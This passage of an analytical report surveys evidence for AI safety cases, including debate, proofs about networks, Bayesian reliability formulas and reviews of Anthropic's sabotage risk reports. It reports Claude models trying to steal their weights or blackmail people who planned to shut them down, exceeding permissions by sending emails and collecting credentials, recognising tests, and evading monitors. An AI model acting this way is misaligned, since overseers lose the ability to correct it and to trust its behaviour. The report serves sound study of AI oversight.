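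In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models in prover-estimator debate on questions about long passages of text. Bob's accuracy stayed at about 60%, and Alice hardly changed her behaviour. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between what the theory rewards and what training can learn, and say that the failure was not just a matter of scale. But their models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters and often split a claim into parts that had little to do with it, which makes them a poor test of a theorem about models that can break down a question. The experiment does show that rewards close to those in the theory are not enough by themselves to make the training work.

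Debate also depends on the critic being better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate without training the debaters and found that it helped only when this condition held. The paper also cites earlier work in which debate did better than other methods of oversight, but became less reliable as the gap between the overseer and the stronger model grew. A developer therefore can't assume that success with today's models will carry over to much stronger ones.

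### Proving something about a trained network

Even a sound theory of training doesn't show what a particular network has learned. But the developer has the network's weights, so it can try to prove something about them directly. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) does this for tiny models that pick the largest number from a list. It proves lower bounds on accuracy, meaning that a model is correct on at least a certain fraction of lists.

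The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible list. This takes about 17 million runs for lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, but about 10^36 runs for lists of 20 numbers, which is far too many.

Understanding the model can make the proof much shorter. Roughly speaking, a model that finds the largest number in a list gives that number the most weight and copies it to the output. If researchers can work out the weight on each number separately, they can compare the numbers in pairs, of which there are only 4,096, and then calculate how badly the model could do on any list. This uses circuit analysis, but the explanation has to cover every list instead of a single prompt.

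The researchers turn their explanation into a program that reads the model's weights and calculates the bound. If the explanation is wrong, the bound is still true, but it may be too low to be useful. A short calculation that gives a bound close to the measured accuracy is therefore good evidence for the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method partly because it rewards accurate and simple explanations, a safeguard that labels on features lack.

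The main obstacle is what the researchers call "structureless errors", the small differences between the explanation and the real network that follow no pattern. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all the errors have the same sign and add up. For 100 errors of size 0.1, that means a total error of 10, whereas if their signs were random, the total would typically be about 1. In a larger network, these allowances could easily grow until the bound was too loose to be useful.

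The 2024 models had one layer and lacked some of the standard parts of a language model. Even then, the researchers could not much shorten the part of the proof about how the model copies a number to its output. Other researchers used the method in 2024 and 2025, but these models are still very far from one like GPT-6 Astra. A safety case would also need a precise definition of what to prove, which is easy to write for "picks the largest number", but nobody has a formula for "does not sabotage research".

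### Estimating instead of proving

The researchers suggested replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studies one such problem, which is how to estimate the probability that a network will produce a particular output, given a precise description of its inputs, when that output is too rare to appear in ordinary tests.

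One method is to find inputs that cause failures, sample them more often than they occur in use, and weight the results to correct for this. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of an input *x* in use and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the sample, each failure on *x* is given a weight of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). A failure on an input that is a million times more likely in the sample than in use therefore counts as a millionth of a failure.

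Another method fits a simple statistical model to the activations that ordinary inputs produce, then calculates how often that model would give activations that lead to the rare output. Researchers can do this without finding an input that causes the failure, which is useful when the trigger is hard to find. In the 2024 comparison on small models, searching for inputs generally gave better estimates than this method.

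Both methods have weaknesses that matter most for very rare failures. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, the search often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, and the estimate then falls to zero. The search method also requires the exact probability of each input, which nobody knows for real users. The activation method tends to overestimate, because real activations contain more extreme values than the simple model allows.

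The newer paper breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. Suppose a score *s* measures how close the network is to producing the output, and it does so when *s* passes *s*₃. Then

P(*s* > *s*₃) = P(*s* > *s*₁) × P(*s* > *s*₂ | *s* > *s*₁) × P(*s* > *s*₃ | *s* > *s*₂).

If each of three factors is one in 100, the event has a one in a million chance, but researchers can estimate each factor from a few thousand samples. This requires far fewer samples than the 3/*n* rule would for the same claim, provided that the score rises on the way to a failure. It would not rise first if a hidden trigger caused the failure all at once. The result is also an estimate, so the true probability could be higher.

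### Proofs about a system in its world

A developer ultimately cares about what happens outside the network. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes combining three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states what must or must not happen, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The output is a quantitative guarantee, which may be a proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

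Suppose an AI controls the gates of a reservoir. The specification is that the water never reaches the top of the dam. The world model includes the assumptions that the water rises by at most 10 centimetres an hour, that the gates take two hours to open, and that open gates stop the rise. The verifier can then prove that the reservoir is safe if the AI always starts opening the gates before the water is within 20 centimetres of the top. The proof holds whatever the AI's method or aims. The verifier can block any action that breaks this rule, so nobody needs to understand the network.

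A proof of safety depends on a world model that nobody can prove right. If a storm were worse than the world model assumed, or a gate jammed, the guarantee would fail even if the proof contained no mistakes. A flawless proof would not have fixed OpenAI's September safety case either, because the case wrongly assumed that the AI model could not reach the live internet.

Under the proposal, the world model only has to cover the effects that matter for the specification. Where those effects are uncertain, it should overestimate the danger if possible. The reservoir's owner, for example, can assume a storm worse than any that is likely instead of predicting the weather. A developer can also use several world models and require the system to be safe in all of them.

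This works well when people know what could go wrong and roughly how bad it could get. It is harder when the AI learns the world model from data. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions alone do not make such a model safe, because errors in its observations, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions. An AI that searches for the best plan may make this worse, since errors in the model can make a bad plan look good.

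*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) offers a possible answer, arguing that agents should learn world models with measurable errors and simplified versions that a verifier can analyse. The agent would detect when reality differed from its model and correct the model as it went. But a measured error is a test result, with the same limits as any other, and correcting the model doesn't help if the first error is fatal.

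The specification can also fail by leaving out a danger, as one for Wentworth's fusion generator would if nobody thought to forbid designs that could become bombs. For the reservoir, engineers have flood records and can state the danger in one sentence, but nobody has comparable records of how people respond to a very persuasive AI, or a complete list of the security flaws in a data centre. A developer can sometimes avoid these problems by giving the AI so few ways to act that a simple world model covers them all. A system that can only open and close a gate is a much better candidate for a proof than one that can write and run any program.

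## Combining the evidence into a degree of confidence

A developer may have thousands of tests without a failure, a partial explanation of how its model works and a proof about one component. Whoever decides whether to release the model needs to know how much confidence these justify together. Engineers who assess safety-critical software have worked out a formula for combining test results with an understanding of how the system works.

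### Joining understanding and tests in one calculation

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, build on the fact that a program with no faults will never fail, however long people use it. Engineers can't be certain that a program has no faults, but careful design and checking may justify assigning a probability, *q*, that it has none. Only dangerous faults count, meaning those that could cause the outcome the safety case has to rule out.

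If there is a dangerous fault, let *p* be the chance that it causes a failure in any one use. A system without a fault passes every test. A faulty one passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, then gives the probability that a system with *n* clean tests is faulty after all:

(1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)^*n* / [*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)^*n*].

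A faulty system fails at least once in *m* later uses with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. Multiplying the two gives the risk of a failure in use:

(1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)^*n* [1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*] / [*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)^*n*].

Nobody knows *p*, so Strigini and Povyakalo choose the value that makes the risk highest. This value is intermediate, because the tests would have exposed a fault that often causes failures, and a fault that almost never causes one does little harm. They prove that no other assumption about the failure rate, including a spread of possible rates, gives a higher predicted risk.

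If *q* is 0.9 and the system has passed 3,000 tests, the risk of a failure in the next use is at most 0.000013, or about one in 76,000. Over a million uses, the risk could be as high as 9.8%. If the system passes a million tests instead of 3,000, that limit falls to 2.6%. The table gives these and other results.

| Clean tests | Later uses | Worst-case risk if *q* = 0.9 | Worst-case risk if *q* = 0.99 |
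|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.0013% | 0.00012% |
| 3,000 | 1 million | 9.8% | 0.98% |
| 1 million | 1 million | 2.6% | 0.25% |
| 10 million | 1 million | 0.37% | 0.035% |

If a system passes 3,000 tests and is then used a million times, the worst fault is one that causes a failure about once in 170,000 uses. The tests would miss it 98% of the time, but a million uses would almost certainly reveal it, so nearly all of the original 10% doubt (1 − *q*) remains as risk. When use far exceeds testing, the risk is close to 1 − *q* and depends almost entirely on how well people understand the system. In this example, raising *q* from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the risk more than running 333 times as many tests.

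Tests matter much more when the developer only needs a prediction for a period about as long as the testing. In Strigini and Povyakalo's example, a car model has a *q* of only 0.5. If the fleet has gone a year without a dangerous failure, the chance of a second year without one is above 80%, even in the worst case.

Without any understanding of how the system works, though, *q* is zero, and the formula allows a risk of up to 100% after any number of clean tests, because someone who is sure that the failure rate is high will put every pass down to luck. The 3/*n* limit avoids this problem only because it does not give the probability that a system is safe.

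An analyst who knows nothing about *p* might instead treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This makes failure rates below one in 3,000 very unlikely before any testing, and those are the rates that 3,000 tests tend to miss. With a *q* of 0.9 and a million uses, the assumption would reduce the calculated risk from 9.8% to about 0.004%. It sounds cautious because it implies that a faulty system would fail half the time on average, but Strigini and Povyakalo warn that such an assumption is deceptively conservative.

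### Where the probability of no fault comes from

The value of *q* is a judgement. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two ways to support it. An organisation may have used the same process to build similar products that turned out to have no faults. Or it may know roughly how many faults a product contains before checking and what share of them the checks catch. If a product starts with two faults on average and the checks catch 95%, an average of 0.1 faults remain. The chance that any remain is then at most 10%, so *q* is at least 0.9.

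Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to include a record of careful development. Strigini and Povyakalo think a list of good practices can support a belief that the product has no faults, especially if the product is simple, but they see no scientific basis for converting that list into a particular failure rate.

The belief that a system has no dangerous faults also has an advantage over test results when the system moves to a new setting. Distribution shift can raise a failure rate, but a system with no dangerous faults is safe however often each kind of input occurs. This holds only if the engineers considered the full range of inputs and the system's task stays the same. For a general-purpose model, that range is very hard to specify.

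AI developers can hardly use either method yet. They have no series of similar models that proved free of dangerous faults, and nobody knows how many such faults a new model contains. Exercises with planted faults measure what share inspectors catch, but natural faults may be harder to find.

Expert opinion is a weak substitute. As Strigini and Povyakalo point out, people estimate probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert on critical software sees few products and rarely learns their true failure rates. Experts have had no such feedback on the worst AI disasters.

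The idea of a model without faults needs adjusting, because a language model's answers vary between attempts and many harmful outputs have some tiny probability. Strigini and Povyakalo allow for "quasi-fault-freeness", in which the failure rate is extremely low but not zero. If *q* is instead the probability that a model fails no more than once in 100 million uses, the 9.8% risk over a million uses rises by about one percentage point.

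A high *q* is easier to defend for a small component than for a whole model. In 2012, Littlewood and Rushby analysed systems with two channels, a complex one and a simple one that is "possibly perfect". Suppose the complex channel fails on one demand in 1,000, and there is a 1% chance that the simple channel contains a fault. The chance that both fail on a given demand is then at most 1 in 100,000, provided a fault in the simple channel does not make the complex one more likely to fail.

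A developer could multiply the failure probabilities of a model trained to behave well and a small program that blocks every command outside a short list. The program is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. But a scheming model might wait to misbehave until it has found a flaw in the program, and then the multiplication is wrong because the two failures are not independent.

### When clean tests stop counting

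One dangerous failure invalidates the argument. It proves that the system has a fault, so an assessor who assumes the worst about everything else must conclude that the failure rate is very high. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this realistic, because people normally withdraw a supposedly faultless product after such a failure, find the cause and start a new assessment.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how to continue an assessment after a failure. The assessor states how likely the failure rate is to fall in each of several ranges, and the method finds the worst case that fits these beliefs. In one example, the assessor wants to be about 99% sure that the next 46 uses will all succeed. An assessor who treats all failure rates as equally likely needs 4,602 tests without a failure. One who divides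 the same belief into three ranges and assumes the worst case within each needs 46,861. If there has been one failure, the total rises to 52,320. For some weaker beliefs, no number of successful tests after a failure would be enough.

When a developer repairs a model after a failure, keeping the failure in the record and assuming the repair changed nothing is more cautious than discarding the old results and starting the count again. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright for this finding.

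The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes conditions in which doubts about independence barely change the result. But when other evidence of reliability is weak, more passed tests can make a cautious assessor less confident, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). This is because a poor system could also produce a very long run of passes if its tests were so alike that passing one nearly guaranteed passing the rest.

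A dangerous model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could also produce such a run, but the formula uses the same *p* for tests and for use. If the model recognises every test and *q* is 0.9, the worst-case risk over a long period of use is still 10% after a million tests. If it recognises only some tests, at most the others count as evidence. A developer therefore needs evidence about evaluation awareness before it can enter any value of *n* in the formula.

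### Releasing in stages

Aircraft certifiers also approve a type of airliner after only about 1,000 test flights, though it may go on to make 100 million to a billion flights, according to Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*. They suggest that certifiers initially need confidence only in, say, the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those flights go well, they become evidence for the next six months, when the fleet is larger, and so on. Rushby and his colleagues call this "bootstrapping" and propose asking certifiers whether it matches how they reason.

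An AI developer could similarly give a model to a few users first. With a *q* of 0.9 and 3,000 clean tests, the worst-case risk over the first 300 uses is only about 0.37%. If those uses go well, the developer can justify a somewhat larger release.

But the stages do not reduce the total risk. On the day of release, the chance of a failure in the first million uses is still as high as 9.8%, because the process moves on to the next stage unless a failure occurs. If the first failure would be irreversible, stages help only if they reveal near misses or give researchers time to understand the model better.

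### Several arguments for the same claim

The formula combines understanding and testing for a single claim about failure. A developer can also present several separate lines of argument, known as argument legs, for the same claim. If one leg is wrong, another may still support the claim.

Suppose each of two legs of a safety case has a 5% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If the same mistake makes both wrong, that chance could be as high as 5%, in which case the second leg would add no confidence.

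For example, one leg might consist of behavioural tests and the other of the model's own reports about its aims. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the model is deceptive, which would make both legs wrong. For each leg to have a 5% chance of error overall, it must also have about a 3.1% chance of being wrong for some other reason when the model is honest. If those other reasons are independent, the chance that both legs are wrong is

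0.02 + 0.98 × 0.031² ≈ 0.021.

The total is 2.1%, more than eight times the figure for independent legs. Adding a third leg that deception could also defeat would barely help, because the total can't fall below 2%. The developer would do better to look for evidence that would be hard for a deceptive model to fake.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, use an equation that measures how much a new piece of evidence adds. If *C* is the claim, *E*₁ the evidence already available and *E*₂ the new evidence, then

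P(*C* | *E*₁ and *E*₂) / P(*C* | *E*₁) = P(*E*₂ | *C* and *E*₁) / P(*E*₂ | *E*₁).

New evidence for a claim raises confidence most when it is likely if the claim is true and unlikely if the claim is false. Suppose that tests have made a developer 80% confident that a model is safe, and that a safe model would always pass a second check. If an unsafe model that passed the tests would also pass this check 90% of the time, a pass raises the developer's confidence only to about 82%. If such a model would pass the check only 10% of the time, a pass raises confidence to about 98%.

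Looking inside a model might provide such a check. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists seven families of evidence, including empirical, mechanistic and expert-driven. Evidence from different families can still fail together if it shares a weakness. For instance, the same AI model may have graded the tests and labelled the features inside the network, or the people who produced the evidence may have faced the same deadline.

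### A number for a whole safety case

Barrett and colleagues, working through Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, tried to calculate confidence in a realistic argument by applying Assurance 2.0 to Goemans and colleagues' cyber template. Under this method, the author first builds a logically sound argument, then looks for defeaters, then decides whether the remaining doubts are acceptable, and only then calculates a probability.

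They concentrated on a small part of the argument, which they had expanded with hypothetical details. Its claim is that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. This rests on three smaller claims: that the developer detects the attack within one day, revises its safety case within five days and switches off the model within one more. Each smaller claim needs evidence and a supporting assumption, such as that a practice shutdown resembles a real one. The argument also assumes that the three steps follow one another without delay. All seven of these elements have to hold.

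Barrett and colleagues used two ways of combining the probabilities. If the elements are independent, the developer can multiply them. Otherwise, it can add up the doubts about all seven and subtract the total from 100%, which gives a lower limit on the confidence. With illustrative probabilities between 60% and 90%, multiplication gave a confidence of about 17%. The doubts added up to 150%, so subtraction gave a lower limit of zero.

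To reach 95% confidence in this one fragment, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven elements, whichever method it used. Barrett and colleagues thought this would be extremely difficult, especially for forecasts such as whether executives would switch off a profitable model. A full safety case has many more elements. If it had 100, the developer would need about 99.95% confidence in each to reach the same overall confidence.

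With these methods, an author who makes an argument more thorough by stating another assumption lowers the calculated confidence, even though the argument depended on that assumption all along. Assurance 2.0 lets people adjust the result by hand to compensate, but then the number depends partly on who adjusts it. Barrett and colleagues also say that both methods assume independence, but only multiplication does. Subtraction gives a valid lower limit even if the doubts are related.

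Someone still has to supply the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make forecasts, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Instead of people, they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in roles such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the copies' probabilities matched how often events happened more closely than the site's own forecasts did.

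Barrett and colleagues then asked the copies about eight defeaters from the cyber template. The estimated chance of being correct was between 62% and 73% for seven of the defeaters, but only 19% for the eighth, that models scheme and resist fine-tuning. Repeated runs produced similar answers, which Barrett and colleagues count in the method's favour because outsiders can reproduce the result. But 50 copies of one model have much the same knowledge and blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Barrett and colleagues expect a mixture of human experts and AI models to work better.

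They also propose a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first. Those that threaten the argument's logic take priority. The others get a score that rises with the chance that the defeater is correct and with the confidence gained if it is wrong, and falls with the effort needed to find out. In their example, evidence that new attacks can go unnoticed for weeks scores 1.38, and evidence that managers may ignore the shutdown procedure scores 0.85. The gain in confidence hardly affects these scores, because it is only 8 percentage points for one defeater and 3 for the other, while the chances of being correct are 75% and 65%. A team that cared about the gain would have to weight it much more heavily.

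Barrett and colleagues recommend giving executives who have to approve a release a chart that separately shows the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the calculated confidence. A single percentage would hide, for example, that the argument was sound but the evidence was thin.

### Whether to use numbers at all

In 2017, Graydon and Holloway examined proposed methods for quantifying confidence in such arguments. Barrett and colleagues report that Graydon and Holloway found some methods could give implausible results. Supporters had usually illustrated the methods with examples instead of testing them in controlled experiments or against historical cases. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods "require further validation" before anyone should recommend them as part of the basis for approving a critical system.

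Many practitioners are sceptical too. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one positively. Some doubted that anyone could reduce a piece of qualitative evidence to one reliable number. The interviewee with the positive view had used Bayesian networks, which can represent how claims depend on one another, and had found that experts could give useful estimates for them.

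Bloomfield and Rushby expect Assurance 2.0 to avoid the problems that Graydon and Holloway found, because it cautiously calculates probabilities, and only for arguments that reviewers have already judged sound. Yet they give little weight to the absolute values and recommend the calculation mainly for less critical systems. They would use it to compare two versions of an argument or to find the weakest part of one. Barrett and colleagues tried the calculation and agree. Giving little weight to the absolute values is a large concession, because the developer of a very dangerous model most needs to know whether the absolute risk is low enough.

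The argument for qualitative judgement is that reviewers can notice problems that a calculation leaves out. Barrett and colleagues mention an outside review that found a missile defence system might launch by accident. Someone involved credited the discovery partly to the reviewers' different mindset, since they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. If the original safety argument had left out this danger, a probability calculated from that argument would not have revealed it.

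Reviewers who judge confidence qualitatively still have to decide how much doubt is acceptable. Suppose a developer claims that the chance of a disaster is below one in ten million per year, as in an example from Buhl and colleagues, and reviewers are 95% confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, the risk might be one in 1,000 per year. The 5% doubt then contributes a risk of one in 20,000 per year, 500 times the claimed limit. Reviewers who only described the argument as "strong" could easily miss this.

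The formula by Strigini and Povyakalo can also be used to calculate the *q* a developer needs to meet a given risk limit. When use will far exceed testing, keeping the worst-case risk below Clymer and colleagues' example threshold of 0.1% requires a *q* of about 99.9%. A reviewer can then ask what evidence could justify that much confidence, without having to trust anyone's estimate of *q*. Engineers may have an answer for a small program that blocks commands, but nobody has yet shown how to get close to that level for a frontier model.

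## Safety cases that developers have published

In October 2025, Anthropic published an argument that its Claude Opus 4 model was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. Anthropic gave no probability because its staff did not think they understood the possible routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on one. The company called the document a pilot. Opus 4 had not reached the level of skill in AI research at which Anthropic expected to need such an argument. Anthropic has since published several similar arguments for more capable models.

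### The argument for Claude Opus 4

By sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) means the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The definition leaves out harm that people deliberately cause with the model, and milder faults such as flattery. The top claim is that this risk is "very low, but not completely negligible". Three claims about the model support it:

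- Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that require more than tens of minutes of work on its own.
- On complex tasks it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

Much of the evidence for the claim about complex tasks is that Opus 4 still failed at simple ones. It made occasional mistakes in two-digit sums, called functions that did not exist in common programming libraries, and tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the model was faking this. The company had worked hard to train the model to be reliable, and its unreliability limited how widely Anthropic used it, which would not help a scheming model. Earlier models had been unreliable in similar ways, so faking would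 have required Anthropic's models to go quickly from being truly unreliable to being both reliable and able to pretend otherwise. This is a good argument for Opus 4, but it gets weaker as models become more reliable.

Anthropic ran three tests for the claim about hiding. In SHADE-Arena, Opus 4 had to do an ordinary task while secretly completing a harmful one. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it could not avoid mentioning the secret task. In the second test, it had to do badly at machine-learning research without a weaker model noticing, and it generally either gave itself away or did adequate work. In the third, it had to misbehave rarely enough to escape spot checks but often enough to succeed at least once, and it did extremely poorly under the conditions most like real monitoring. Anthropic was "not highly confident" that it had elicited the model's full ability in any of these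 tests. This seriously weakens an inability argument, although the model failed badly enough to leave some room for error.

The claim about goals rests mainly on an alignment audit, which used well over a dozen kinds of test and hundreds of hours of conversation between people and the model. In extreme invented situations, Opus 4 sometimes tried to steal its own weights or blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. This was rare in the final model, which nearly always described openly what it was doing. Anthropic therefore saw these actions as reactions to unusual situations, not signs of a lasting goal. The audit made no significant use of interpretability. Anthropic was confident in it partly because the same methods had been enough to find planted faults in two exercises, including the one by Marks and colleagues.

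These three claims are not independent lines of argument. To hide a dangerous goal from the audit, a model would have to recognise the tests, behave well in all of them and never write down why. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was too unreliable to do this, so the claim about goals depends partly on the claims about ability. A much more reliable model would weaken all three claims at once. Anthropic warned that models in the near future might be able to subvert many of its assessments and safeguards.

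The general claims give less reassurance about harm from a single action, so Anthropic also examined nine specific pathways to catastrophe. These included planting hidden weaknesses in code, corrupting the training data of later models and running unauthorised copies inside the company. For each pathway, Anthropic assessed how much protection came from the model's limited ability, the model's goals, monitoring or other obstacles. It was least able to rule out the model leaking secrets to harm the company, but it also considered this pathway the furthest from a catastrophe.

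Anthropic stated that the argument covered Opus 4.1, which was similar enough to qualify, but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. Both excluded models had shown more awareness of being tested, which Anthropic treated as a warning that its methods might soon stop working.

### What outside reviewers could check

METR explains in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that it received drafts of the report with and without the passages that Anthropic removed for publication, along with other materials.

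METR discovered through its questions that training had put some pressure on the model's written reasoning, which probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information there. Anthropic's staff had misunderstood this because of internal miscommunication. The problem matters because all three tests of hiding relied in some form on monitoring the model's reasoning. Anthropic said it had moved away from this kind of training in its newer models.

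An internal team at Anthropic also reviewed the pilot. According to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), both this team and METR endorsed the risk level but doubted some of the argument and evidence. METR had to take many of Anthropic's statements on trust, and said its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review. METR's endorsement is therefore good evidence that the argument follows from Anthropic's statements, but weaker evidence that those statements were all correct.

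When METR (2026) reviewed the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, it saw five passages withheld from the public, read a draft of the internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It also used its own measurements of the length of tasks the model could complete. METR wrote one review of the version dated 11 February and another of a revised version received on 3 March. It recommends the first review, which assesses the argument as Anthropic originally made it.

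METR was more critical of a later document, Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026). In it, Anthropic argued, among other things, that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed little risk of catastrophe by automating AI research. METR concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

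The objection about speed is probably more serious. Anthropic could fix the survey by collecting better data, but even perfect evidence that full automation is far off would not rule out a dangerous acceleration before then.

Timing also limited the review. METR published it on 8 May, a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that neither the February report nor the review covered.

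### How the argument changed as the models improved

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 orders its argument differently from the pilot. It begins with reasons to expect good behaviour even before the model is tested, including experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty researchers have had in deliberately making a model that is coherently or subtly misaligned. It then presents the alignment audit and argues that Opus 4.6 could not undermine it. The model's limited reliability on complex tasks, which came first in the pilot, is now one of the reasons given for that last claim. The new order puts more weight on the model's inclinations and less on its limited abilities.

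The rating stayed at "very low but not negligible", though the evidence of good behaviour was mixed. According to NDTV, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had occasionally sent emails without permission to complete a task, and had aggressively collected authentication tokens, which work like passwords, during internal use. A model can do this without any lasting hidden goal, but such behaviour makes it harder to argue that the model reliably stays within its instructions.

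In its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic still rated the overall risk very low, but higher than for previous models, and said that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. Three days after publication, it corrected the report to say that red-teamers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. A control argument needs a test of the whole system, because a model that cannot beat one component may still find a way around it.

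Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting Mythos Preview work widely as an agent inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Long tasks on networked computers are hard to test in a day. The Institute concludes that developers should rely mainly on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. That would have caught this behaviour sooner, but monitored use is a safe way to gather evidence only as long as developers can recover from the failures it reveals.

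For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also made more use of evidence from inside the model than it had for Opus 4. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that interpretability tools showed the model often suspected it was being tested without writing this down. This finding weakened the case for safety because it gave Anthropic a reason to discount some of the model's good behaviour in tests.

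### The rating rises to "low"

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report on the period up to mid-July. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Model 2 is an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable released model at the time.

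The argument is more explicit than in the pilot. As thezvi explains in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic divides the risk among three sources: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. The risk from each source is

P(it occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents.

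The equation is true by definition, and thezvi doubts that it is useful because nobody knows how to measure its terms. But it shows what each of Anthropic's claims is for. Anthropic argues that the known misalignment does little catastrophic harm, that unknown misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, and, less confidently, that the expected harm from situational misalignment is low. It thinks its safeguards would probably limit harm from known or situational misalignment, but are only "somewhat likely" to limit harm from an unknown problem that affects most situations. Together, these claims would make the risk very low, but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain of them.

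Anthropic acknowledges that many of the claims depend on another, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". These are abilities to reason or act without leaving signs that a monitor could detect. The evidence is that the models do badly in tests of hidden reasoning and disguised actions. But thezvi objects that a model with strong covert capabilities might also recognise those tests. He finds some reassurance in the evidence from inside the models, and still thinks the claim is probably true for now.

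He is less convinced that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. A mistake in an outside company's test environment had given them internet access. According to thezvi, this happened in 141,006 runs, and Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records. This is direct evidence against any broad claim that the company would notice, but it does not show that Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's work fails as often, because the error was in another company's test environment.

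thezvi also rejects the claim that safeguards are somewhat likely to limit the harm from widespread misalignment that nobody has discovered. If nobody has noticed the problem, he argues, nobody is likely to have dealt with it. This is right about safeguards that depend on detection, such as withdrawing a model. It is less right about restrictions on access, which can limit the harm from a misaligned model even if nobody suspects it.

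Anthropic's final step is to claim that its list of pathways is good enough. The August list has eight and no longer includes the leaking of company secrets, which Anthropic had been least able to rule out in 2025. Dropping it is defensible, since Anthropic had also considered it the least catastrophic. But thezvi rightly says of any such list that a developer learns little about an unexpected ninth threat by preparing for eight named ones.

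The report also disclosed failures in Anthropic's procedures. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company went eleven months without noticing a gap in the filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, another Claude model then searched for misuse in every message people had sent during that time, and flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and a sample of 30 others, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

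Anthropic corrected its February report and rightly concluded that it was now more likely to have similar problems it did not know about. A safety case that relies on a filter needs evidence that the filter is switched on. That evidence is much easier to collect than evidence about a model's goals, yet Anthropic missed the gap for almost a year.

Other disclosures that thezvi lists include a group of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, a production training run that directly trained on misaligned behaviour, and considerable exposure of the models' written reasoning to grading. This exposure weakens the claim about covert capabilities, and METR had uncovered a problem of this kind through its questions a year earlier.

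ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic kept its rating for the automation of AI research at "low", but with less confidence, because models now score so high on its best tests that the tests can't measure further progress. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so when thezvi wrote.

### How system cards argue for release

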